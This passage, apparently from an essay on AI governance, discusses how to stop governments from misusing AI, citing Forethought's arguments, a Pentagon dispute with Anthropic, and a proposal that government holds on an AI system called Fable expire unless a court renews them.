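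Governments are the hardest operators to bind. Forethought argues that a leader acting alone couldn't remove every safeguard. For example, a government can't unilaterally change the terms on which a company supplies it with AI, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to act only if they see an easy opportunity, so even a removable safeguard might deter them. But contract terms are a weak defence if a government can respond as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, by cancelling the contracts and blacklisting the company.

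A legislature could require the government's holds to expire unless a court renewed them. The June order that took Fable offline applied "until further notice". Under such a law, officials would have had to justify it to a judge or let it lapse. This works only while judges are independent. A ruler who controlled the courts could have every hold renewed, and one who also controlled the legislature could repeal the requirement.
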